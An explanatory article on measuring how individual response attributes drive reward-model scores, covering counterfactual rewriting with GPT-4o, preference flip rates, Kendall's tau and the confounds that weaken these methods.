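# Global sensitivity analysis of reward models: measuring how much each evaluation attribute drives preference scores

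## Reward models, evaluation attributes and sensitivity profiles

Global sensitivity analysis of reward models is a family of methods for identifying which qualities of a text raise or lower the score that a reward model gives it. A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then use its scores in place of human judgement to fine-tune a chatbot, pick the best of several candidate answers, filter training data or grade a finished system. The score alone does not show whether a response did well because it was correct or because it was long. To find out, researchers change one quality of a response, score the altered text with the same reward model, and repeat this over many prompts.

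Two groups developed the founding methods. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) counts how often changing an attribute of one response reverses a reward model's choice between two responses. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much such a change moves the score on average.

### From pairs of responses to a score

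The usual construction, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, starts from a language model and adds one small layer. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and the added layer reduces that list to a single score, r. The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, plus a label for the response that a human rater preferred. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the labels:

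P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is about 0.82. Equal scores would give 0.5. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), averaged over all the labelled pairs. The loss for this pair is about 0.20 if the rater preferred A and about 1.70 if the rater preferred B, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

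Some reward models learn from ratings of individual responses instead of comparisons between pairs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from NVIDIA, to train models that predict five ratings for each response. They then combined three of the predictions into one score, with a weight of 0.8 on correctness, 0.65 on helpfulness and 0.45 on coherence. The weights show how each predicted rating counts toward the score, but as Jiang and colleagues observe, a list of ratings does not explain why the model gave each one. A high predicted rating for correctness could still come from a confident tone. Jiang and colleagues' method works on both kinds of reward model because it needs only one overall score per response.

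### Why one score means little by itself

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 1.5 and the probability at 0.82, so nothing in the training data favours one version of the model over the other. The added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt, since r(x, y) + f(x) fits the labels exactly as well as r(x, y) for any function f of the prompt x. Wang and colleagues point out that, as a result, under a model trained on pairs, a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. More data would not remove this ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, given enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

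Training on pairwise preferences does not guarantee that score levels are comparable across prompts, but in practice they can still carry information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) took six reward models and subtracted from each score the mean score of other responses to the same prompt, which leaves every comparison within a prompt unchanged. It then used the original and adjusted scores to select the top 30 percent of a pool of responses to many different prompts. For all six models, human ratings of the selected responses were lower with the adjusted scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, so their scores held some usable information about quality across prompts even though the training formula does not require it.

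Scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so a sensitivity measurement keeps the prompt fixed and compares scores within it. Any amount that depends only on the prompt then cancels out. The result can be the altered response's score minus the original's, or whether the model's preference between two responses has changed. In the second case, the chosen response is the one the model scores higher, regardless of what human raters thought, the other is the rejected response, and the margin is the gap between their scores. If response A is chosen with a margin of 1.5, an edit that makes A less polite and lowers its score by 1.0 leaves the preference in place, while one that lowers it by 2.0 reverses the preference.

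### Evaluation attributes

An evaluation attribute is a nameable quality of a response, such as correctness or verbosity, that someone can increase or decrease. Many attributes in the literature began as instructions to raters. Under the *HelpSteer2* guidelines, raters were to score each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and to pass or fail it on safety.

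These guidelines define some attributes differently from what their names suggest. Correctness covers completeness as well as factual accuracy, so a true answer that omits something loses marks. Complexity describes the language, from words a child could understand to the professional vocabulary of a lawyer or doctor. Verbosity depends on what the prompt calls for, so two responses of equal length can receive different scores. In one worked example, the prompt asks for a yes or no on whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 and 2. Helpfulness is hardly a separate quality, because the guidelines define it as the overall quality rating.

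Other attributes come from the instructions given to a language model that rates responses. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 instructions with four responses each and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They split the overall judgement into these four attributes to make the rating less ambiguous. A reward model trained on these ratings learns GPT-4's interpretation of the attributes, which may differ from a person's. Jiang and colleagues drew on both datasets for their list of fifteen attributes and added others that a language model had proposed.

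### Guideline, rater and model

A guideline states what raters should reward. Finding out what they actually prefer requires observation, and what the reward model scores highly is a separate question.

Guidelines often don't specify how much each attribute should count when attributes conflict. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators chose the better report in each pair with four named dimensions in mind. The researchers set no weights because they wanted the data to capture the trade-offs people make unprompted. The guideline therefore can't show whether the raters cared more about one dimension than another.

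The ratings in *HelpSteer2* give some indication of how raters weigh different attributes. Across its responses, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. In the older HelpSteer dataset, the figures were 0.85 and 0.26. Wang and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that their raters gave less weight to verbosity, but the responses had also changed, which weakens this evidence. For example, the correlation between helpfulness and coherence fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which Wang and colleagues attribute to stronger language models writing coherently nearly all the time. An attribute that hardly varies cannot predict much of the difference in helpfulness, even if raters care about it a great deal.

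Raters also disagree with each other. After the *HelpSteer2* team excluded about half of the annotations, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may fall back on superficial features. Length is the one most often suspected. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66 percent of the human raters' above-chance preference for better outputs was associated with length, under one assumption about how length acts. The better outputs also tended to be longer, so the figure does not establish a bias.

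A reward model is trained on raters' labels without access to the guideline the raters were given, so any feature that helps predict the labels can affect its scores. Wang and colleagues caution that models trained on response pairs may associate length with quality because longer responses are more helpful on average. If a model is highly sensitive to verbosity, it may have learned this from raters who departed from the guideline, or the raters may have followed the guideline and the error may have arisen in the model. Measurements on the model alone cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also compare those measurements with what human raters reward.

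### One response, many prompts

A local finding concerns one change to one response, while a global finding is a pattern over many prompts. An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. In one of their test conversations, a user asked about betting on dog fights, and the chosen response avoided a direct answer. When they made that response ruder by inserting "the hell", two reward models raised its score. These were a small model from the OpenAssistant project, which they call v2, and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters.

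They then gathered 110 similar cases and scored each response with and without the phrase. The small model preferred the rude version in 56 percent of them, so its behaviour in the dog-fight conversation was fairly typical. The larger model did so in only 30 percent, so its behaviour in that conversation was an exception. These results still cover only one phrase and one dataset of conversations about harmful requests. A global finding applies only to a stated set of prompts. A model's sensitivity profile lists its sensitivity to each attribute on such a set.

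Benchmarks for reward models typically report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Two models can rank every pair the same way, and so have identical accuracy, but be sensitive to different attributes. Jiang and colleagues compared v2 with its predecessor v1, which has the same architecture but different training data. In one test, both models gave a higher score to a response that withheld private information about a phone number than to one that tried to trace the number's owner. The researchers then worsened the higher-scoring response along one attribute at a time. The five changes that lowered v1's score most all reversed its ranking of the two responses, including changes to tone and assertiveness. Only two of the five changes that lowered v2's score most reversed its ranking, and they affected informativeness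 and the handling of private information.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that v1 does not identify the privacy problem and that v2's preference has a more trustworthy basis. The first conclusion is too strong, because worse handling of private information also reversed v1's preference. In this example, v1 reacts to privacy as well as to many other attributes. The example still shows that accuracy can miss differences between models, since a benchmark would have marked both correct on this pair. For their wider comparison of three reward models, they kept only the pairs on which all three preferred the same response, so that differences between the profiles could not come from disagreement about the original responses.

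### Why averages over existing responses mislead

Another way to estimate sensitivity takes much less computation and requires no rewriting. It labels each response in a large set as having or lacking an attribute, then subtracts the average score of the responses without the attribute from the average score of those with it. Reber and colleagues use film reviews to illustrate the flaw in this method. If the negative reviews in a dataset also happen to contain more typing errors, the difference between the averages mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of the errors.

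Suppose a reward model gives every review 3 points, subtracts 2 if it contains typos, and ignores sentiment. If 10 percent of positive reviews and 60 percent of negative ones contain typos, positive reviews average 2.8 points and negative ones 1.8. An analyst comparing these averages would conclude that positive sentiment adds 1 point, when it has no effect. Collecting more reviews with the same typo rates would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

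The average difference measures a correlation between attribute and score. A sensitivity profile is meant to record a causal effect, that is, how the score would change if the attribute changed and everything else in the response stayed as it was. In symbols, with R for the score and W for the attribute, the cheap method estimates

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

while the wanted quantity is

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

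where E stands for an average, X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one response that differ in the attribute and in nothing else. Statisticians call this second quantity the average treatment effect.

To measure how an attribute affects a reward model's score, researchers need a second version of a response in which only that attribute differs. They ask a language model to write it, but the language model can also correct typos, which may change the score. Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and scored them with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. One of these reviews, which began with "It", scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. GPT-4o then restored the original opening and kept the corrected spelling, and the score stayed at −5.6. The two-point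 increase therefore came from correcting the typos, although a comparison of only the first two versions would have suggested that it came from changing the opening letter.

To measure a reward model's sensitivity, researchers choose and define a list of attributes, then collect prompts with responses. For every response and attribute, they create a probe, which is a rewrite of the response meant to change only that attribute. They score the original and the probe with the same reward model and record how far the score moved or whether the preference flipped. They then combine the records for each attribute over all the prompts to produce a sensitivity profile.

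## Choosing the attributes and writing the probes

A sensitivity profile covers only the attributes that researchers thought to include, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the probes. In November 2024, Jiang and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research and Imperial College London set out a procedure for choosing attributes and writing probes, which they presented at ICLR 2025.

### A list of fifteen attributes

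Jiang and colleagues first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt, both responses and the reward model's scores for each comparison in their test sets, and asked which attributes might have caused one response to score higher. GPT-4o suggested 27 attributes, most often clarity, followed by relevance and harmlessness. Humour and assertiveness were among the rarest.

The researchers merged similar suggestions and compared the result with existing datasets. The final list includes complexity, an attribute in *HelpSteer2* that GPT-4o had not suggested. They added honesty from *UltraFeedback*, but renamed it "avoid-to-answer" and defined it as whether the response avoids a direct answer. This is different from honesty, since a refusal can be honest. They left out instruction-following because their test conversations did not focus on it.

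GPT-4o had no access to the reward model's scoring process, so its suggestions were guesses. The request also included appropriateness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity as examples, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to name them. The final list follows.

| Attribute | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Politeness, suitable style, absence of sarcasm |
| Assertiveness | How certain the response sounds and whether it passes judgement |
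| Avoid-to-answer | Whether the response avoids a direct answer |
| Clarity | Whether it is clear and easy to read |
| Coherence | Whether its contents are self-contained and clear |
| Complexity | The mental effort a reader needs to understand it |
| Correctness | Factual accuracy |
| Engagement | Whether its language tries to engage the person asking |
| Handling of private information | Whether it touches on personal or sensitive information |
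| Harmlessness | Whether it touches on unsafe, immoral or illegal behaviour |
| Helpfulness | Whether it addresses the points in the question |
| Informativeness | Whether it provides informative knowledge |
| Neutrality | Absence of bias towards particular groups |
| Relevance | Whether it fits the context of the question |
| Verbosity | How many relevant details it has, and whether it is too long |

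Many of these definitions overlap. A helpful response, which addresses the points in a question, will usually be relevant and informative too, so it is hard to make it less helpful without changing its relevance and informativeness. Clarity is part of the definition of coherence. Verbosity combines excess length with the number of relevant details, and the number of relevant details is close to informativeness. Researchers need to account for these overlaps statistically when they compare attributes.

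The definitions of complexity, assertiveness and verbosity also don't specify whether "better" means more or less of the attribute, yet GPT-4o had to make responses "better" or "worse" on each. If a reward model were highly sensitive to verbosity, this could mean that it rewards longer responses, that it penalises them, or that GPT-4o lengthened some responses and shortened others.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided this ambiguity by choosing five features that they suspected reward models of overvaluing: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Each of their probes increases one feature, so the direction is always known. Their list is also narrower and omits correctness and harmlessness. Any fixed list can miss something that drives the scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) raises this objection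 to Jiang and colleagues' method and tries to meet it by letting a language model describe differences between responses freely.

### Rewriting in two steps

Jiang and colleagues wanted each probe to be a well-formed text that stayed close to the original but might still reverse the reward model's preference. They therefore made the chosen response worse and the rejected response better. GPT-4o wrote the probes in two steps.

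One of their examples is a request for advice about a school exam. In the first step, GPT-4o receives the question, the two responses, their scores and the list of attributes. For each attribute, it picks out the relevant words in the chosen response. For helpfulness, these might be the words that name a particular study method. The same word can appear under several attributes.

In the second step, GPT-4o receives the question, responses and scores again, along with a single attribute, its definition and the words it picked out. It has to rewrite the chosen response to be worse on that attribute and to answer the question less well than the rejected response. The changes should centre on the selected words. To reduce helpfulness, GPT-4o made the exam advice vague, which lowered the response's score but left it above the rejected response. To reduce harmlessness, it encouraged the student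 to cheat, which flipped the preference.

The researchers repeat the second step for every attribute, then run the whole procedure on the rejected response with "better" in place of "worse". Each comparison therefore takes 32 requests to GPT-4o and yields 30 probes, 15 for each response.

### How often the probes flip a preference

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on three human preference datasets: *HelpSteer2* and the "harmless" and "helpful" parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They drew 30 comparisons from each dataset, repeated the draw five times, and used three small OpenAssistant reward models: v1 and v2 (0.4 billion parameters each) and pythia (1.4 billion).

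The researchers compared their probes with those from two simpler methods. Polyjuice, a 2021 tool based on the language model GPT-2, generates variations of a sentence for testing text classifiers. For the other method, they asked GPT-4o to make random changes to each response, without mentioning any attribute. Both methods also produced fifteen probes per response. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which at least one probe flipped the preference. The last column gives the percentage in which both responses had such a probe. The researchers reported no Polyjuice results for *HelpSteer2*.

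| Data | Method | Chosen response | Rejected response | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Attribute probes | 76 | 85 | 69 |
| | Polyjuice | 74 | 40 | 26 |
| | Random rewriting | 64 | 38 | 22 |
| Helpful | Attribute probes | 81 | 98 | 80 |
| | Polyjuice | 97 | 14 | 13 |
| | Random rewriting | 84 | 23 | 21 |
| *HelpSteer2* | Attribute probes | 83 | 39 | 33 |
| | Random rewriting | 86 | 5 | 4 |

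The attribute probes' advantage over random changes comes almost entirely from the rejected responses. Random changes tend to damage a text, so they often push a chosen response below its rival but rarely improve a rejected response enough to overtake the chosen one. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4o to make that improvement. The comparison shows that GPT-4o can follow this instruction, but it doesn't show that each probe changed the right attribute. A rewriter that ignored the attribute and improved the whole response could produce the same figures.

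The researchers also measured how much the probes differed from the originals. They counted word changes and measured differences in meaning by comparing numerical encodings of the texts, where 0 means no difference. On all three datasets, the attribute probes were closer in meaning to the originals than the probes from either simpler method. On the harmless data, for example, their average distance was 0.36, compared with 0.69 for Polyjuice and 0.70 for random rewriting. The attribute probes also changed fewer words on two of the datasets, but more than either alternative on the helpful data.

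The attribute probes were less diverse, however. On the helpful data, the average difference in meaning between two probes of the same response was 0.20, compared with 0.46 for Polyjuice and 0.29 for random rewriting. Jiang and colleagues argue that texts close to the same original will inevitably be closer to each other, and that using fifteen named attributes still guarantees some variety. The second argument holds only if probes for different attributes change the response in different ways.

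The researchers tried two other versions of the prompt to see whether it mattered that GPT-4o centred its changes on selected words. A stricter version allowed GPT-4o to delete, replace or insert words only at the selected places. This kept the probes closer to the original but reduced the share of harmless comparisons in which both responses had flipping probes from 68 to 49 percent. A freer version dropped the restriction altogether, which raised the word distance on *HelpSteer2* from 0.31 to 0.50.

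Removing the restriction had its most striking effect on the helpful data, where the share of comparisons with at least one non-flipping probe for each response fell from 74 percent to 13 percent. In the other 87 percent, all fifteen probes of at least one response flipped the preference. When every attribute produces a flip, it is impossible to tell from the flips which attributes matter more. Jiang and colleagues kept the original prompt wording because it gave the best balance between flipping and non-flipping probes.

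### When a probe changes the overall quality

The results of that test also show a weakness in the prompt. GPT-4o has to produce a response that is better or worse overall than its rival, and it can see from the scores which one the reward model prefers. The prompt doesn't forbid other changes. Suppose the chosen response gives the correct date of an event and the rejected response gives a wrong one. If GPT-4o has to make the rejected response clearer and better than the chosen one, it may correct the date. Any rise in the score would then count as sensitivity to clarity, even if the corrected date caused it.

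Even with the restriction to selected words, all fifteen probes of the rejected response flipped the preference in a quarter of the helpful comparisons. Some of these comparisons may have had such small margins that almost any improvement would have been enough. But removing the restriction made flips much more common without changing the margins between the original responses, so the number of flips partly reflects how much freedom GPT-4o had to rewrite.

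The distances also suggest that probes for different attributes share many of their changes. On the helpful data, the probes were on average 0.28 from the original in meaning. Distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two encodings, so two probes that had moved away from the original in unrelated directions would be about 1 − 0.72² = 0.48 apart. The measured average distance between probes was only 0.20. This is a rough calculation from averages, and Jiang and colleagues measured diversity separately among flipping and non-flipping probes, which may make diversity look somewhat lower, but the gap is still large. The shared changes could be general improvements, GPT-4o's usual writing style, or both.

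In one conversation about betting on dog fights, GPT-4o wrote five probes to improve the rejected response, one each for appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance. All five mentioned that this kind of betting is illegal, and the reward models scored each one higher than the original response. A profile would count these increases as evidence about five attributes, although the probes shared much of their content. To improve the same response's handling of private information, GPT-4o added details about how to identify winning dogs, which have little to do with privacy.

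### Telling the rewriter to change nothing else

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reuses the second-step prompt and adds a line that forbids changing anything except the attribute. But the prompt still shows GPT-4o both scores and requires the new response to beat the other one. If changing the attribute alone doesn't achieve that, GPT-4o has to break one of the two instructions.

Reber and colleagues use a simpler prompt, telling GPT-4o, for example, to make a response longer and change nothing else. The prompt specifies the direction of the change. It includes no scores or rival response, so GPT-4o has no target for overall quality. GPT-4o still makes unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. When a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so the researchers had to add an instruction against this.

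Their published samples include changes that are harder to avoid. In one, a chatbot asks what the user means by "task rabbit". GPT-4o was asked to make this response more positive and replaced it with an explanation of the Task Rabbit service. The score from the reward model ArmoRM rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but the rewrite had turned a request for clarification into an answer. In another sample, GPT-4o made a response more negative by changing "able" to "unable" in a list of what a criminal justice degree can provide. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, but the list had probably also become false, so the fall can't be attributed to sentiment alone.

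Reber and colleagues also found that some attributes do not apply to every response. A neutral question about folding clothes has no clear sentiment, and two rewrites turned it into a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They look for such cases by eye and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined. They correct for other off-target changes by rewriting each response twice, which can cancel changes that GPT-4o makes when rewriting in either direction, such as fixing typos. The double rewrite would not remove a change in truthfulness that reverses along with the sentiment.

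Bharadwaj and colleagues follow the same procedure, but they forbid other changes only in the prompts that ask GPT-4o to make a response longer, shorter or more structured. Their prompts for jargon, sycophancy and vagueness don't include this restriction. To make a response vaguer, GPT-4o must mention a wider range of topics in little detail, so breadth changes by design. Even with the restriction, their sample of a longer response changes more than length. The original lists three benefits of exercise in one short sentence. The longer version adds jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, which makes it more specific and more technical.

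Their appendix also contains an apparent mistake. The prompt printed for reversing an increase in structure is word for word the prompt for reversing sycophancy, an instruction to remove language that agrees with the user. This may only be a copying error, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the supposedly unstructured responses may have kept their lists.

### Measuring off-target changes

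Formulas can measure some attributes directly, which makes it possible to check a rewriter without relying on anyone's judgement. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, did this for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They asked language models to change three of the four attributes at a time in passages from news articles, social media posts, novels and film or television synopses, with 2,048 requests in all. They treated each text as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, so that a request specifies a direction and a distance. They then calculated

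off-target share = (movement at right angles to the requested direction) / (total movement)

A share of 0 means the text moved only in the requested direction. If it moves equally far in that direction and at right angles to it, the share is about 0.71. The best model in the test, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median of 0.718. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, the model tended to make it more formal too. It made larger errors when asked to go against this tendency, for example by making a text harder to read but less formal.

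The test included the version of GPT-4o that Reber and colleagues used for their rewrites, as well as newer models such as GPT-4.1. Newer and larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had much the same problem with off-target changes. All of these models have since been superseded, so the figures may not hold for the rewriters available in late 2026.

The median of 0.718 probably overstates the problem for probes. The measure also counts errors in the balance between the three attributes a request asks to change, and a probe targets only one. In a smaller test by Chang and colleagues with one target, either reading difficulty or formality, Llama-3.1-8B had an average off-target share of 0.147. But the model often failed to make the requested change: it copied 13 percent of the texts unchanged, and its average error in the requested direction was almost as large as the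 change itself. Further training with these errors as a penalty reduced that error by about 70 percent, while the off-target share stayed nearly the same at 0.160. A rewriter can therefore learn to make larger changes to one attribute without a matching increase in the off-target share, at least for these two attributes, which formulas can measure.

Telling Llama-3.1-8B to change nothing else, even if the text would sound unnatural, slightly reduced off-target changes, but they remained severe. Without this instruction, the model came closer to the requested amount of change. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest measured error worked better, but each doubling of the number of attempts helped only slightly.

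Other studies have found that language models make unrequested changes in ordinary editing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave language models essays that people had written in 2021. The models significantly altered the meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. In *CLEAR* (2025), language models that rewrote arguments shortened them by between 5 and 37 percent on average, depending on the model. A probe for another attribute could similarly change the length, and the reward model might react to the length instead of the attribute.

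Human checks are more favourable, though people do not always agree on whether a rewrite changes the meaning. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 282 rewritten claims and considered 81.8 percent consistent with the originals, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.25 out of a possible 1. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) automatically introduced specific flaws into scientific papers. Annotators found that 90.2 percent of the edits damaged the argument as intended and 79.4 percent were minimal. Those edits each targeted a particular claim or step of reasoning, while making a response "less engaging" could involve changing every sentence.

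A rewriter can also change too little. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that language models asked to rewrite a text so that it belonged to a different category often made superficial edits, such as inserting "not", that didn't fully change the category. A probe like this will usually fail to flip the preference, so the profile will show low sensitivity even if a complete change would have strongly affected the reward model's score.

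Researchers can reject poor rewrites before scoring them. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses only pairs that meet limits on length and on the overlap in wording between the two versions. It also requires the rewriter to "keep every fact, number, name and claim" when shortening a review. The length and overlap limits would catch a response that had doubled in length or lost most of its original words, but not a change from "able" to "unable".

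## Counting how often a probe flips the preference

Scoring the probes produces thousands of numbers, but a sensitivity profile needs only one per attribute. For each attribute, Jiang and colleagues calculate the preference flip rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the probe reverses the reward model's choice between the two responses.

### Flipping and non-flipping probes

Let y⁺ be the chosen response to a prompt x and y⁻ the rejected one, so that r(x, y⁺) is higher than r(x, y⁻). For each attribute a, GPT-4o writes a worse version of the chosen response, y⁺ₐ, and a better version of the rejected response, y⁻ₐ. These probes flip the preference under the following conditions:

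Chosen side: r(x, y⁺ₐ) < r(x, y⁻)

Rejected side: r(x, y⁻ₐ) > r(x, y⁺)

Each probe's score is compared with the original score of the other response. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected response 0.5. A less clear version of the chosen response that scores 0.8 still wins, but a less correct version that scores 0.1 loses. Similarly, a clearer version of the rejected response that scores 1.7 still loses, but a more correct version that scores 2.3 wins. The preference flips only if the chosen response's score falls, or the rejected response's score rises, by more than the margin of 1.5.

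A probe that doesn't flip the preference is also informative. In this example, the chosen response would still win if it were less clear, but not if it were less correct.

### From single flips to a rate

Over N comparisons, the flip rate of attribute a on the chosen side is

F⁺(a) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[r(xᵢ, y⁺ᵢ,ₐ) < r(xᵢ, y⁻ᵢ)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The rate for the rejected side, F⁻(a), uses the other condition. If the probe for harmlessness flips the preference in 300 of 400 comparisons and the probe for engagement does so in 100, their flip rates are 75 and 25 percent.

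Jiang and colleagues reason that the more often changing an attribute reverses a model's preference, the more weight the model gives that attribute. This assumes that the probes for different attributes make changes of about the same size. GPT-4o might make a response less harmless by adding a dangerous suggestion and less engaging by deleting a friendly closing line. Harmlessness would then have the higher flip rate even if the model gave both attributes equal weight.

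Rewrites that target no particular attribute also flip some preferences. In the earlier test, where GPT-4o made random changes to chosen responses, at least one of the fifteen rewrites flipped the preference in 64 to 86 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset. If only one rewrite flipped the preference in each of those comparisons, the average flip rate for a random rewrite would be 4 to 6 percent, and the real rate is probably higher. An attribute with a flip rate of 10 percent may therefore affect the preference little more than a random rewrite does.

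*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) offers a way to allow for this. It studied how often chatbots reverse an answer when the user disagrees, replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection and subtracting the flip rate without the objection from the flip rate with it. An equivalent control for a reward model would be a rewrite that left every attribute unchanged, and its flip rate would be the baseline for all fifteen.

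### Three models, one set of probes

For their global experiment, Jiang and colleagues took 500 comparisons from each of their three datasets and kept those on which the three small OpenAssistant models (v1, v2 and pythia) preferred the same response. They then used the same probes for all three models.

The models can share probes because the filter keeps only pairs where they agree on the chosen response. If two models disagreed, a probe written for one would push in the wrong direction for the other. With shared probes, a difference between two models' flip rates can't come from GPT-4o having written a harsher probe for one of them.

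The filter probably also removes many close pairs, since models are most likely to disagree on those. If so, the flip rates come from comparisons that are somewhat more clear-cut than the datasets as a whole.

Using the same probes for every model can make their profiles look more alike than the models are. If GPT-4o's probes for clarity happen to be unusually drastic, clarity will have a high flip rate in all three models.

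The flip rates also have sampling error. Even if all 500 comparisons had passed the filter, a flip rate near 50 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Attributes whose rates differ by less than that can easily swap ranks in another sample.

### Comparing rankings with Kendall's tau

To compare two profiles, Jiang and colleagues rank the attributes by flip rate and calculate Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. The calculation goes through every pair of attributes and checks whether both rankings put the same one higher:

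τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Suppose one model ranks the attributes in the order correctness, harmlessness, clarity, verbosity, and another model swaps harmlessness and clarity. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs of attributes and disagree on one, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

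Fifteen attributes form 105 pairs. If two rankings of n attributes have nothing to do with each other, tau still varies around 0 with a standard deviation of

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

which is about 0.19 for n = 15. Two unrelated rankings will therefore give a tau above 0.38 or below −0.38 about 5 percent of the time, and a value of 0.1 or 0.2 is no evidence that two profiles are alike.

The formula assumes that every order of the attributes is equally likely, which is doubtful here. Helpfulness, relevance and informativeness overlap so much that their flip rates tend to rise and fall together. The fifteen attributes therefore behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and tau varies more by chance than the formula predicts.

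Tau also does not reflect the size of the differences between flip rates. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it by the same amount whether their flip rates are 41 and 40 percent or 80 and 40 percent. A low tau can mean that two models react to very different attributes, or that most attributes have nearly the same flip rate and their order is largely noise. On the harmless data, the ranking for v2 differed from those of the other two models. Telling which explanation applies requires the flip rates.

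### Why chosen and rejected responses need separate counts

The flip rate on the chosen side shows which qualities a winning response must keep to stay preferred. The rate on the rejected side shows which improvements are enough to make a losing response win. Jiang and colleagues found that the two rates often rank qualities differently. When they compared each model's two rankings, tau ranged from 0.03 to 0.49.

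A tau of 0.03 means that the rankings agree on the order of about 54 of the 105 pairs of attributes and disagree on 51, which is no better than chance. At 0.49, they agree on about 78 and disagree on 27. This is roughly two and a half standard deviations above 0, so the rankings are related, but knowing which attributes lower a response's score when it loses them would still be a poor guide to which ones raise the score when it gains them. Averaging the two rates would hide the difference between losing and gaining an attribute.

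The difference must come from how far the probes move the scores, not from how close the comparisons are, because a chosen response and its rejected counterpart share the same margin. Some attributes may have much room to change in only one direction. A harmless response can become much more harmful but hardly more harmless, so the harmlessness probe may flip many preferences when applied to chosen responses and few when applied to rejected ones.

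GPT-4o may also be better at damaging some qualities than at improving them. It can make an answer incorrect by adding one false statement, but to correct a wrong answer it has to know the right one. The reward model may also react unevenly, for example by penalising rudeness heavily but rewarding extra politeness only a little. Only this last explanation concerns the reward model, and the flip rates alone are not enough to distinguish it from the others.

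The direction of the asymmetry also varies with the data. In the earlier test of the probes, comparisons in *HelpSteer2* were more likely to have a preference-flipping probe for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and the reverse was true in the helpful data.

### Close pairs flip more easily

The main weakness of the flip rate is that a flip depends on the margin as well as on the probe. Suppose making a response less polite always lowers its score by 1.0. The table shows four comparisons with different margins.

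| Original margin | Margin after the probe | Flip? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | No |

The flip rate is 50 percent. If all four margins were 1.5 instead, the same effect would produce a flip rate of 0, even though the average margin would have risen only from 1.3 to 1.5.

When an attribute lowers every score by the same amount d, its flip rate on the chosen side is the share of comparisons with a margin below d. The same model can therefore have very different flip rates for the same attribute on two datasets with different margins. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a model that separates most responses by a wide margin will have low flip rates for every attribute.

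The same doubt applies to the phone-number example. Jiang and colleagues trusted v2's preference more than v1's because fewer changes reversed it. But if v1 had preferred the same response by only a small margin, almost any loss of quality would have reversed its choice, whatever that choice was based on.

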